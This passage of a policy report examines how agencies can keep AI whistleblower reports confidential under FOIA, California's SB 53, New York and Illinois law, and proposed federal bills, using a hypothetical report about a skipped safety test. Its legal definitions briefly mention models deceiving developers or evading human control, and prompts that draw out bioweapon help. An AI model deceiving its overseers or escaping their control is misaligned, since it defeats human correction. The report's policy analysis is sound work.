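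The department withdrew several thousand documents after lawyers said the errors had affected nearly 100 victims. Its deputy attorney general said the errors affected ".001 percent" of the material, but a spokesperson later told NPR that 0.1 percent of pages, or more than 3,000, had exposed identifying information. That is a hundred times the earlier figure. By then media outlets and people on X had begun publishing the names, so taking the pages down could not undo the harm.

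Officials also found that a list of names was not enough. The department told judges that victims and their lawyers had pointed out new identifiers, such as nicknames, email addresses and family names, which required more searches, according to Michigan Public (2026). In November 2026 a House Oversight Committee report blamed "deficient redactions", presumably due to the speed of the review. The committee also described claims that the department had hidden the names of alleged co-conspirators, according to the Associated Press' *House Oversight Committee criticizes Trump administration over release of Epstein records* (2026).

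Two careful people can read a 12-page report in an afternoon, so an AI agency has less excuse for missing a name. Duplicates are the bigger danger, because copies of the report may remain in forwarded emails, briefing notes and drafts, and a different person may redact each one. The agency should decide once what to redact and make the same redactions in every copy. It should remove project code names, usernames and the names of small teams as well as the engineer's name.

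Before releasing a redacted file, staff should delete the redacted text, not just cover it, and then convert the pages to plain images. They should also clear the file's metadata, which can include the author's name, the editing history and the time the file was saved. A colleague who did not do the redacting should then try to search for, copy and uncover the redacted text.

None of this helps if the company traces leaks by giving each employee a slightly different version of a document, with a changed word or an extra space. Any sentence the agency releases from that document might then identify the engineer. The agency should ask the engineer whether the company does this and, if so, argue for withholding the original wording because it could identify the source.

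## State public records exemptions in California, New York and Illinois

If the engineer sends the sample report to a state attorney general rather than a federal agency, the state's public records law applies instead of FOIA. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a study from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, covers California, New York and Illinois, three states that have enacted laws on frontier AI. Laws in all three states address transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

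California's law exempts some employee reports from public records requests. Illinois tried to do the same, but its exemption cites the wrong section of the act. New York's exemption appears not to cover employee reports. Two other frontier AI bills, Nebraska's LB 1083 and Utah's HB 286, are not among the laws AEI covers, and neither seems to have passed.

### What SB 53 exempts

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. The text, in California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), takes three kinds of record out of the California Public Records Act:

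- reports of critical safety incidents sent to the Office of Emergency Services (OES)
- developers' assessments of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of frontier models
- any "covered employee report" made under the act's whistleblower chapter

A covered employee is one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Such incidents include losing control of a model in a way that injures someone, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in one of a few listed ways, such as through expert-level help with a biological weapon.

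If the engineer is a covered employee, this exemption is much easier to use than any FOIA exemption. The Attorney General's office doesn't have to show that the training method has commercial value, that the prompts would endanger anyone, or that an investigation is still open. It can permanently withhold all 12 pages, including part (a), the page about the skipped test, which a federal agency would probably have to release eventually. The public gets only an anonymised annual summary of such reports, starting in January 2027.

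California's constitution gives the public a right of access to government records. A law that limits this right must include findings that show what interest the limit protects and why it needs protecting. Section 6 of SB 53 states that publishing details from the exempt records could endanger people or hamper officials responding to an incident. It does not mention trade secrets or the whistleblower's identity.

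That omission probably doesn't invalidate the exemption, since public safety is a good enough reason by itself. But the constitution also requires courts to read limits on access narrowly. A requester could argue that a single page about a skipped test threatens nobody. That argument would probably fail, because the exemption doesn't depend on whether a particular page is dangerous. Narrow reading is more likely to matter where the wording is unclear, and "covered employee report" is unclear in two ways.

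SB 53 doesn't define what counts as a report by a covered employee. The term presumably includes documents that the employee attached, but it may not include what officials later write about them. An investigator's memo assessing the employee's claims is not a report by a covered employee. Illinois lawmakers dealt with a similar problem for safety audits by exempting the auditors' work papers, notes and "derivative documents" as well as the unredacted audit report. SB 53 has no such wording for employee reports, so the Attorney General would need another exemption to withhold the memo.

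Second, to claim the exemption, the office has to know that the author is a covered employee, which may be impossible if the report is anonymous. Even when it does know, the requester, who may be the company, can infer from a refusal letter citing the covered-employee clause that the source works on safety risks. If California has another exemption that covers complaints from anyone, the office would do better to cite that one.

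### Employees and contractors who fall outside

It's unclear how many employees SB 53 protects. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that a broad reading could include anyone who works on information security, because theft of model weights can be a critical safety incident. A narrow reading would include only the members of the safety team who deal with catastrophic risk. LawAI thinks the law likely covers most employees whose work relates to AI safety, but says a court may have to decide. An engineer who trains models and heard about the skipped test from a colleague might or might not be covered.

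Employees who aren't covered can still report under section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who tell a government agency about a suspected violation of law. SB 53 leaves those rights intact and adds to the violations they can report, because it requires large frontier developers (those with annual revenue above $500 million) to follow their own published safety frameworks. If the framework promised the test that the company skipped, any employee could report the omission as a violation. Smaller developers have no duty to publish a framework, so an employee there who isn't covered would need to point to some other law that the company broke.

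However, the special exemption applies only to a "covered employee report", which excludes reports from employees who aren't covered. Two engineers at the same company could send the Attorney General the same 12 pages, and only one copy would be exempt under SB 53. It's difficult to see a reason for this, since the prompts in part (c) are equally dangerous whoever sends them, and the finding in Section 6 is about dangerous information.

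Contractors have even less protection. An analysis for the California State Assembly (2025) lists among the changes to the bill that contractors were removed from the whistleblower protections. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. According to LawAI, frontier companies often rely on contractors for safety evaluations and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). A contractor may therefore be the person who knows most about a skipped test.

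LawAI suggests that someone who works full-time for one company on a long contract might persuade a court that they are really an employee. The Labor Code supports this argument because it generally presumes that a worker is an employee unless the hiring company proves otherwise. The argument is much weaker for someone employed by an outside testing firm.

A covered employee could also lose the exemption by reporting to OES. SB 53's whistleblower chapter protects reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority and certain people inside the company, but it doesn't list OES. LawAI notes that an employee may still report a violation of law to OES under the general statute. A requester could then argue that the report wasn't made under the whistleblower chapter and so isn't exempt. OES could answer that another clause of SB 53 lets it pass on reports from covered employees, so the Legislature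 must have expected it to hold some. The requester might reply that these would be copies from the Attorney General. An employee can avoid this dispute by reporting to the Attorney General instead.

Tech Policy Press' *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* notes that SB 53 doesn't say whether "Attorney General" means California's or the federal one. It almost certainly means California's, because the act lists federal authorities separately and requires the Attorney General to send annual summaries to the state Legislature. It is also unclear, according to the article, whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority. If the engineer reports to a federal agency, SB 53's exemption doesn't cover the agency's copy, and the agency has to rely on FOIA's exemptions.

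Members of the public may report critical safety incidents to OES, and SB 53 exempts those reports regardless of the sender's job. A contractor could use this route after a model injured someone. It wouldn't help with the sample report, because every category of critical safety incident except deception by a model requires actual harm, and the sample report describes only a skipped test and an alarming set of results.

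### California's general exemptions

A report that falls outside SB 53's exemption isn't automatically public. The Public Records Act has its own exemptions, and it also lets agencies rely on privileges in the state's Evidence Code. Five grounds could apply:

- Section 7923.600 of the Government Code exempts records of complaints to the Attorney General and OES, and of investigations by them. It also covers investigatory files that other agencies compile for law enforcement or licensing.
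- Section 1040 of the Evidence Code protects official information, meaning information that a public employee acquired in confidence at work. Unless another law forbids disclosure, the agency must show that the need for confidentiality outweighs the need for disclosure.
- Section 1041 lets an agency withhold the identity of an informer who reported a violation of law in confidence. It also requires the agency to weigh confidentiality against disclosure.
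- Section 1060 gives the owner of a trade secret a privilege to stop others from disclosing it, unless this would tend to conceal fraud or cause injustice.
- Section 7922.000 of the Government Code is a catch-all. An agency may withhold any record if the public interest in withholding it "clearly outweighs" the public interest in disclosure.

The exemption for complaints and investigations is the strongest of these because it names the two offices most likely to receive an AI report. It also applies regardless of who complained, so it covers a contractor's report to the Attorney General. The California Supreme Court held in 1993 that the exemption for investigatory files does not expire when the investigation ends, unlike FOIA's Exemption 7(A). In 2001 it held that the exemption also covers inquiries into whether anyone has broken the law.

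As a result, the Attorney General can probably withhold a report from an uncovered employee or a contractor despite the gap in SB 53. When the author is a covered employee, the office can also cite the complaints exemption instead of SB 53, which avoids revealing that the source works on safety. The gap is more serious at an agency that neither enforces laws nor issues licences, because its files may not qualify as investigatory. Such an agency would have to justify withholding each part of the report separately.

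The agency could use the catch-all to withhold the dangerous prompts in part (c). Withholding them under FOIA would be very hard, but the catch-all doesn't require the information to have commercial value or the agency to have a law enforcement purpose. An official could explain that publishing the prompts might help someone make a biological weapon and would teach the public little about the government. The same argument would probably fail for part (a), because the page contains nothing dangerous and the public has a strong interest in knowing that an agency received a warning about a skipped test.

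The trade secret privilege fits the training method in part (d), but the company, or someone acting for it, has to claim the privilege, and it can't do so unless it knows about the report. An agency that wants to protect the engineer could instead argue under the catch-all that the public has an interest in keeping employees willing to report and in not giving one company's methods to another. A judge might accept this argument, but it is less certain to succeed than a trade secret claim supported by the company's evidence.

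The informer privilege under section 1041 applies only if the person reported a violation of law. A covered employee has the right to report a catastrophic danger even when the company has broken no law, but an employee who does so might not qualify as an informer. The agency would then have to rely on the complaints exemption, the official information privilege or SB 53 itself.

### Permission to refuse

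California's Public Records Act generally lets an agency withhold exempt records, but its exemptions don't prevent the agency from releasing them unless another law prohibits disclosure. Under SB 53, a covered employee report is "exempt from" the act, so nobody can use the act to demand it, but no clause of SB 53 makes it an offence for an official to publish it.

This can benefit the public. If the company tells reporters that it completed every required test, the Attorney General could publish part (a) to correct the record. But the engineer's confidentiality then depends on the judgement of whoever holds the office. The federal securities provision is stricter because it forbids the SEC to disclose information that could identify a whistleblower.

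A company that learns of a planned release could sue to stop it. A California appeals court allowed such lawsuits in 2012, and they resemble the reverse-FOIA suits that companies bring against federal agencies. In both, the company must show that some other law prohibits the release. For part (d), it would probably cite its trade secret rights, but it might have no law to cite for a set of prompts with no commercial value.

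### Who inside California's government can read a report

SB 53 requires California's Office of Emergency Services to take "all necessary precautions" to limit access to reports about internal use of frontier models. Only staff with a specific need to know may see them, and the office must protect them from unauthorised access. This duty appears in the subdivision on large developers' summaries and applies only to the office. An engineer's whistleblower report will probably go to the Attorney General, who has no matching duty.

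An employee's lawyer could argue that the phrase "any reports related to internal use" covers a whistleblower's report about internal use. The surrounding text makes this hard to argue, and the argument would help only if OES received the report. The law restricts access to a company's own account of its risks but not to an employee's evidence that the account is false, even though leaking the employee's evidence could do more harm to more people.

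The Assembly analysis helps to explain this. One change to the bill required developers to give OES confidential summaries of their risk assessments for internally used models, instead of publishing the assessments. The access rule suits that arrangement, and the Legislature did not extend the rule to employees.

LawAI finds that SB 53's external reporting channels have no requirement of anonymity or confidentiality, unlike the internal channel that large developers must set up, which has to accept anonymous reports. This is true of SB 53's own provisions, but the act also lets covered employees use the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline. Section 1102.7 of the Labor Code requires officials to keep information from hotline callers confidential during the initial review of the call, including the caller's identity and the employer's name. This duty doesn't cover documents sent by post,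 and the section sets no rule for what happens after the initial review. An engineer who wants its protection should therefore call first and ask how to send the documents.

OES has set up an online portal and, on the California Cybersecurity Integration Center's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page, invites developers and members of the public to submit reports "confidentially". This goes further than SB 53, which requires a confidential channel only for companies' summaries of their internal-use assessments. But the page lists only those summaries and critical safety incidents as kinds of submission. It doesn't mention employee reports, so an engineer who used the portal might have to describe a skipped test as an incident.

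Employees should also avoid the public input form on the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. The department uses it to collect input for its annual recommendation on whether to update the act's definitions. It warns people not to include confidential or proprietary information and directs incident reports to the Cybersecurity Integration Center. If an engineer pasted a training method into this form, someone requesting the records could argue that the engineer had not submitted it in confidence.

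California is still deciding how SB 53 should work in practice. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., November 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the law as having companies design their own safety practices and government bodies check their claims. It lists how to triage information about incidents among the early choices that will shape the state's approach for years. That choice includes who reads employees' reports and how quickly, since these reports are one of the few ways officials can check a company's account against inside evidence.

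LawAI argued that both OES and the Attorney General would need specialised expertise to evaluate AI risks. OES has started to acquire some, since one of the Carnegie study's writers now works there. The Attorney General's first annual summary of employee reports should show outsiders roughly how many the office has reviewed.

In November 2026 California published recommendations for strengthening the law. They include mandatory safety standards, wider incident reporting and the power to order a dangerous model shut down, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). None of the main proposals in the announcement concerns the confidentiality of employee reports.

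The Legislature could still help indirectly by broadening the definition of a critical safety incident. More reports to OES would then be exempt, including reports from contractors. More employees might also count as covered, because their status depends on the same term. But SB 53 defines the term separately for incident reporting and for whistleblowers, so the Legislature would have to amend both definitions to achieve both results. The two definitions already differ. Theft of model weights that causes only property damage is a critical safety incident in the whistleblower chapter but not in the reporting chapter.

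### New York

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its records exemption appears to cover only incident reports and companies' assessments of risk from internal use. If so, only the general exemptions in New York's Freedom of Information Law could keep an employee's report confidential. Officials should check the act's final text before they promise confidentiality under it.

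The general exemptions apply to any record that fits them, so a requester would go too far in arguing that lawmakers who exempted two kinds of AI record meant all others to be public. But these exemptions are narrower than California's, and the agency must give a specific justification for each thing it withholds.

Protection against retaliation depends less on a worker's job in New York than in California. New York's general whistleblower law, section 740 of the Labor Law, covers many independent contractors as well as employees. It also protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if the company broke no law. LawAI points out that California's general law does neither. A contractor therefore has better protection against retaliation in New York, but the contractor's report has weaker protection against a records request there.

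Four of the general exemptions matter most. The first covers trade secrets, as well as information from a commercial enterprise if its release would substantially injure the enterprise's competitive position. This injury requirement resembles the harm test that the Supreme Court removed from FOIA in *Argus Leader*. A New York appeals court held in 2016 that an agency doesn't need to prove competitive injury for a genuine trade secret, so the training method in part (d) should be fairly safe from disclosure.

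The table of test results in part (b) is a harder case. If it isn't a trade secret, the agency must show that a commercial enterprise submitted the table or that it was derived from information obtained from one, and that its release would cause substantial competitive injury. The engineer isn't a commercial enterprise. The agency could argue that the table contains the company's information, but a requester could reply that the agency obtained nothing from the company. FOIA's Exemption 4 avoids this problem because it covers information obtained from any "person".

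The second exemption covers records whose disclosure could endanger the life or safety of any person. It is the best ground for withholding the prompts in part (c). FOIA's Exemption 7(F) has similar wording but covers only law enforcement records. New York's version applies to any agency's records, so an office that only studies AI risk could use it. The office would still need evidence that the prompts are dangerous, as under 7(F).

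The third exemption covers law enforcement records, but only to the extent that disclosure would cause certain harms, such as interfering with an investigation or identifying a confidential source. The Attorney General could use it to withhold the whole report while an investigation is open. Once the investigation closes, the office would probably have to release part (a) without the details that point to the engineer. The fourth protects personal privacy and would cover most of the names in part (e).

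These exemptions are also permissive. New York's highest court explained in 1986 that an agency may choose to disclose records even when an exemption applies. The engineer should therefore ask the agency for a written promise of confidentiality, though an official can't promise to withhold what the law requires the agency to release.

### Illinois

Illinois's AI safety law specifically exempts employee reports from public records disclosure, but the exemption contains a mistake. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on July 6, 2026, according to McDonald Hopkins' *Big tech, meet big oversight* (2026), and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The text of the law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, exempts five kinds of record from the state's Freedom of Information Act: incident reports, internal-use assessments, unredacted safety audits, auditors'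 working papers, and "any covered employee report made under Section 30".

Section 30 is a short clause that makes the act's duties additional to those in other laws, and it doesn't concern employees. The whistleblower protections are in Section 20. They closely follow California's and define a covered employee the same way, but they also protect reports to Illinois's emergency management agency. The act also amends the Freedom of Information Act, but the amendment only refers back to the list of five exemptions, so it repeats the mistake.

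Read literally, the fifth exemption covers nothing, because nobody can make a report under Section 30. A court could treat the number as a drafting error and read it as "Section 20". There is a good case for doing so, because the phrase "covered employee report" can sensibly refer only to the whistleblower section, and courts try to avoid readings that leave a clause with no effect. A requester would answer that the legislature should correct its own mistakes, because the state's records law presumes that every record is open and requires an agency to prove an exemption by clear and convincing evidence.

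The court would probably correct the number, but an agency shouldn't have to depend on that. The legislature could remove the doubt by changing one digit. Until it does, an official who receives a covered employee's report should identify a second ground for withholding each part of it.

The mistake may come from copying and renumbering. Another Illinois bill with the same purpose, *SB3312*, followed California's reporting rules so closely that it kept a reference to reporting incidents "to the State of California". The exemption in SB3312 named only incident reports and internal-use assessments. SB 315 has an extra item for employee reports, which suggests that its drafters meant to protect those reports but got the number wrong.

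Illinois improves on California by applying its need-to-know rule to the Attorney General as well as the emergency management agency. But the rule uses the same phrase as California's, "reports related to internal use of frontier models", in the same place, so it probably doesn't cover employee reports either.

Employees who aren't covered can use the state's general Whistleblower Act, which protects good-faith reports to a government agency about violations of law or a substantial and specific danger to the public. SB 315 adds a clause to that act that protects employees who disclose a violation of the new AI law, and the clause doesn't specify who must receive the disclosure. It might therefore protect an engineer who went to a newspaper, though a court could decide that the legislature didn't intend this. Neither the clause nor the general act makes the report a covered employee report.

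The general exemptions in the Illinois Freedom of Information Act apply to everyone outside the special exemption. One protects law enforcement and administrative enforcement records if disclosure would unavoidably identify a confidential source or a person who filed a complaint. It should protect the engineer's or contractor's name, as long as the office treats the report as an enforcement matter. The Attorney General is the safest recipient for this purpose, because only that office can sue for most of the act's penalties.

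Unusually, the Illinois exemption for trade secrets and commercial information applies only if the person supplying the information claims at the time that it is proprietary, privileged or confidential. A company's lawyers will normally add this claim when the company files its own documents, but an engineer probably won't know to do so. Without the claim, the agency might have to release the training method in part (d). An intake form could solve this with a box for the sender to tick. The agency must also show competitive harm to "the person or business", and it is unclear whether that means the sender or the company that owns the information.

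Part (c) is the least secure in Illinois. The state has no general balancing clause like California's, and its exemption for records that would endanger someone's life covers only enforcement records. If the office never opened an enforcement matter, it might have to rely on the exemption for security measures and vulnerability assessments, which is a poor fit for a set of prompts. Correcting the reference to Section 30 would solve this for covered employees but not for contractors.

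### The sample report in each state

State agencies have less time to work through these questions than federal ones, which get 20 working days. California gives an agency ten days to decide whether it will release records, and up to 14 more in unusual circumstances. Illinois gives it five business days, with a possible extension of five more. New York also gives five business days, but within that time an agency only has to acknowledge the request and say when it expects to answer. An office that waits for a request before working out whether a report's author is a covered employee may run out of time.

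The predictions below assume that the state's attorney general received the report, investigated and closed the case, and that the sender claimed confidentiality for the company's information. New York's law appears not to distinguish between covered employees and others, so its two entries are the same.

| State | If a covered employee sent the report | If a contractor sent the report |
|---|---|---|
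| California | The office can withhold all five parts under SB 53 | The office can probably withhold all five parts as a complaint to the Attorney General |
| New York | (a) Release without identifying details; (b) withhold only if competitive injury is provable; (c) withhold as a danger to life; (d) withhold as a trade secret; (e) remove names | The same |
| Illinois | The office can withhold all five parts if a court reads "Section 30" as "Section 20"; otherwise the result is the same as for a contractor | (a) Release without identifying details; (b) and (d) withhold if competitive harm is provable; (c) withhold only if it counts as an enforcement record that would endanger someone; (e) remove names |

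## Writing a confidentiality clause for an AI whistleblower bill

An agency that receives an AI whistleblower's report today has to protect it by combining exemptions that Congress wrote for other purposes. One clause in a new law could provide most of that protection, but Congress hasn't passed one. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that by mid-September 2026, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor. Bills that aren't enacted before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse. Sponsors who want to try again will have to reintroduce them, and can fix the text when they do.

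Current bills mostly protect either the whistleblower's job or the reports that companies file about themselves. None of the five compared below clearly exempts a report like the engineer's from FOIA.

### What the federal bills protect

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792, 2025) would prohibit employers from retaliating against current or former employees and contractors who report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the Attorney General or a member of Congress. It covers reports of violations of federal law and of failures to deal with a substantial and specific danger to the public. But the bill has no FOIA exemption, and it doesn't require recipients to keep reports secret or store them safely.

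An employee who suffers retaliation would complain to the Department of Labor, which would have to notify everyone named in the complaint, including the employer. The bill borrows this procedure from an aviation whistleblower law, which requires the notice to include the allegations and the substance of the evidence. Some notice is unavoidable because the employer has to know the allegations to respond to them. The bill could still require the department to leave technical attachments and the names of other sources out of the notice.

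The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports people inside AI companies, thinks S. 1792 already does most of what a strong law should. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for the group, suggests amendments in five areas, including reporting channels. The initiative also wants the law to impose a duty of confidentiality on agencies that covers both the whistleblower and the information.

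The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, contains similar retaliation rules and two FOIA exemptions. Neither exemption covers an employee's report. The first covers information that a "covered entity" gives to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office in the Commerce Department. A covered entity is an organisation, or group of organisations, that can develop or evaluate advanced AI, so an individual engineer doesn't count. The second covers reports by licensed outside auditors.

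The draft would also have the Center set up a channel for any member of the public to "confidentially" report a critical safety incident. Only staff with a specific need to know could read these reports, but the draft has no FOIA exemption for them. The Center would have to rely on the ordinary exemptions to keep them confidential, and the ones for law enforcement records might not apply. State attorneys general could also opt in to receive the reports, so a requester who got nothing from the Center could try a state with weaker exemptions.

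In July, Obernolte and Trahan turned the frontier AI part of their draft into a separate bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925, kept the public channel, the need-to-know rule and the state opt-in. It dropped the whistleblower protections, as *congress moves at tech pace the frontier act*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out. An employee could still use the confidential channel, but the bill would not protect them if their employer found out.

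According to the same post, the sponsor's summary listed California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 among the state laws that the July bill would override, at least on transparency, audits and incident reporting. If a court decided that the override covered SB 53's records exemption for employee reports, an engineer in California would lose a strong state protection with no federal replacement. The July bill also narrowed the definition of a critical safety incident. The June draft included any failure of a model's "risk-mitigation measures", which might have covered the skipped test in the sample report. The July definition requires a breach involving model weights, actual harm, loss of control or deception by the model.

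The best confidentiality clause is in the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), sponsored by Representative Nathaniel Moran. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) describes a bill with the same purpose, introduced on June 25. Developers would have seven days to report incidents to the Commerce Department, such as a model evading human control or helping with biological weapons. The information would be exempt from FOIA and from state and local records laws. Filing it would not waive trade secret protection, and any other agency that received it would be bound by the same protections.

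This clause covers only what developers submit, and one part of it could hurt whistleblowers. The government could not use a developer's report to regulate the developer or take enforcement action against it, but could rely on information that it had "obtained independently". An employee's report might therefore be the only copy of the facts that investigators could act on. The company would then demand proof that the information came from somewhere else, and the employee's report would be the best proof.

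U.S. Senator Mark Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* would create a public database of AI incidents. Companies, public bodies, civil society groups and academic researchers could contribute, and their submissions would be exempt from FOIA. The bill doesn't list individual employees as contributors. An engineer could ask a civil society group to pass on a report, but would risk losing federal trade secret immunity, which covers disclosure to officials and attorneys.

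The database would anonymise "those affected" by an incident, which doesn't obviously include the person who reported it. Officials would have to consult the developer of the system involved before publishing anything about a safety incident, which is fair to the developer but could alert it to a leak. Another part of the bill, on threats to the security of AI systems, protects information provided by an "individual". That might cover an employee who reported an attempted theft of model weights, but probably not one who reported a skipped biological test.

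| Proposal | Does it exempt reports from FOIA? | Does it limit sharing? | Does it protect identity? | Does it set a security standard? | Does it punish leaks by officials? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | No | No | No | No | No |
| Great American AI Act draft | Only information from AI organisations, and audits | Need-to-know access, but states can opt in | Confidential channel and anonymised annual report | "Necessary precautions" only | Not in its reporting or whistleblower sections |
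| FRONTIER Act, July version | Not in the section that creates the public channel | Need-to-know access, but states can opt in | Confidential channel and anonymised annual report | "Necessary precautions" only | Not in that section |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Yes, for developers' reports | Other agencies must apply the same protections | No rule for employees | Commerce must write procedures | No specific penalty |
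| Secure A.I. Development Act | Yes, for what eligible contributors share | No general limit | Anonymises "those affected" | None for incident reports | No |

### Where the bills stood in December 2026

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three newer proposals that now get most of the attention: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a draft SAFE AI Act from three House members. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate advanced models and block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, so the threat to SB 53's exemption has receded for now.

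These proposals make a confidentiality clause more urgent, because a regulator that can block a model is an obvious place to send a warning about it. The SAFE AI Act would also place government evaluators inside AI companies, where employees might report to them in person. An evaluator who hears about a skipped test this way needs to know whether the conversation is a protected report.

| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 |
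|---|---|
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Introduced in May 2025 and referred to a Senate committee; not law |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft from June 2026; part of it became the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act | July version referred to House committees; Trahan has since revised it |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | House bill from June 2026; not law |
| Secure A.I. Development Act | Senate bill from 2026; not law |
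| MONITOR Act | New Senate bill; not law |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft |

LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists six sponsors from both parties for the July version and shows that it is pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

### Two older laws to copy from

Congress has already written confidentiality rules for sensitive technical reports, and a drafter can reuse much of the wording.

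The Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 encourages companies to tell the government about weaknesses in systems such as power grids. A company that volunteers this information attaches a short statement that it expects protection. The information is then exempt from FOIA, and state and local governments that receive a copy can't release it under their own records laws. Officials may use it only for limited purposes, including criminal investigations. An official who knowingly discloses it without authority faces a fine, up to a year in prison, or both, and loses their job.

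The act also preserves the government's right to obtain the same information in other ways. Without that rule, a company could shield an embarrassing document by volunteering it.

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 covers compulsory reports of serious cyberattacks. It has an explicit Exemption 3 clause and overrides state records laws. The receiving agency must protect reports at least as well as federal rules require for "moderate impact" systems, meaning those where a breach could do serious harm, and must publish anonymised findings every quarter.

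Neither law works for whistleblower reports without changes, because both were written for senders who own the information. Under the 2002 act, the sender can consent to wider use. If a drafter copied that rule, the engineer could consent to the release of the company's training method. Both laws also restrict the use of a report against the company that filed it, on the theory that companies won't confess if they can be fined for it. An employee usually files a report to get the government to act against the company, so the drafter must leave those restrictions out.

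### Whom and what to cover

The simplest rule is to cover any individual who reports in confidence. A narrower rule can leave people out, as SB 53's exemption does by depending on the whistleblower's job. Gitau and colleagues warn that even S. 1792 could leave out some evaluators contracted to test frontier models.

When a law protects people from dismissal, covering each additional person imposes a duty on some employer, which is a reason for narrower coverage. That reason carries less weight for a confidentiality clause, which imposes its duties on the government. The main risk of broad coverage is that a company will ask a friendly employee to "report" a document in order to hide it. The 2002 act's rule about other sources removes most of this risk.

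The clause should also cover dangers that break no law. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, cite a June 2024 open letter from 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The signers complained that ordinary whistleblower laws protect reports of illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them weren't illegal yet. An agency should be able to protect someone who reports a skipped safety test without first deciding whether the law required the test.

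To protect a report's contents, the clause has to mention attachments and any agency records that repeat those contents. Otherwise an official who summarises a training method from the report in a memo creates an unprotected copy. The clause shouldn't cover everything officials write about the report, because an agency's decision to do nothing is its own conduct, and existing exemptions already protect some of its internal deliberations.

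### A duty or a permission to withhold

Like SB 53, a bill that only makes reports "exempt" would usually leave officials free to publish them. This lets officials warn the public when needed, but the engineer has to depend on their judgement. The security provisions in Warner's bill go further and require officials to withhold information "without discretion". That wording follows a 2015 law on sharing information about cyber threats.

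A duty also gives the company, and perhaps the engineer, a law to cite in a lawsuit to stop a release.

But a single rule for the whole report is probably a mistake. The case for requiring officials to withhold information is strong for the sender's identity, hazardous detail and trade secrets, since nobody can reverse their release, but weak for the bare statement that a company skipped a test. A drafter can make withholding mandatory for those three categories and give officials discretion over the rest. Exemption 3 allows both kinds of rule.

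### Citing Exemption 3

The clause must explicitly cite Exemption 3 of FOIA, as Congress has required since 2009. The safest citation is "section 552(b)(3) of title 5". The Great American AI Act draft uses it for information from AI organisations, but its exemption for audit reports cites only section 552, which is all of FOIA. A court might enforce that exemption anyway, since an earlier Congress can't bind a later one to particular wording, but a requester would still have a credible argument that the audits are public.

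Exemption 3 also frees an agency from FOIA's foreseeable-harm requirement. The agency wouldn't have to explain to a judge how releasing a particular prompt would hurt a company's business, or describe a dangerous page in enough detail to show that releasing it would cause harm. This saves a lot of work, but it removes a check on careless withholding, which is a reason to define the protected categories narrowly.

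Drafters should also watch for expiry dates. In the June draft, the Center's legal basis, including its FOIA exemption, would end after three years. Reports already in its files could then lose their protection unless the law preserved it.

### Sharing and notices

LawAI argues that one secure official channel could ease industry's worries about whistleblower laws. S. 1792 protects reports to any regulator or law enforcement agency and any member of Congress, and companies can reasonably doubt that all of these recipients know how to keep a training method confidential. One office is easier to train and inspect than several hundred, but it can also ignore every report it gets. A sensible compromise is to recommend the secure channel but also protect employees who report elsewhere.

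The protections should still apply when an agency shares the report, as in the AI Incident Reporting Act. They should also bind state officials, since otherwise a report would be only as private as the weakest state records law allows. Because current notice rules leave the question uncertain, the clause should say that the agency does not have to tell the company about the report when someone requests the records or files a lawsuit.

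### Penalties

An unlawful leak of a training method may already be a crime under the Trade Secrets Act, but a leak of the engineer's name or of a prompt with no commercial value may not be. A drafter could apply the same penalty to all three kinds of leak. If the penalty is very heavy, though, officials who fear prison may refuse to show a biological prompt to a biologist who could assess it. Limiting the offence to people who know they are breaking the rules reduces this problem.

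Criminal penalties do little for a whistleblower whose identity is exposed. If a clerk attaches the wrong file to an email, nobody has committed a crime, but the whistleblower may still lose their career. A right to sue the government for the resulting loss would help more and would give agencies a financial reason to be careful. The clause also needs an exception for officials who lawfully tell an inspector general or Congress that their own agency has ignored a report.

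### Time limits and public summaries

A single expiry date for a whole report would be too early for some parts and too late for others, because they need secrecy for different lengths of time. A training method may be worthless to competitors in three years, or someone else may have published it by then. A prompt that gets a model to help with a pathogen could stay dangerous for as long as any available model responds to it. An engineer may want to stay anonymous for an entire career.

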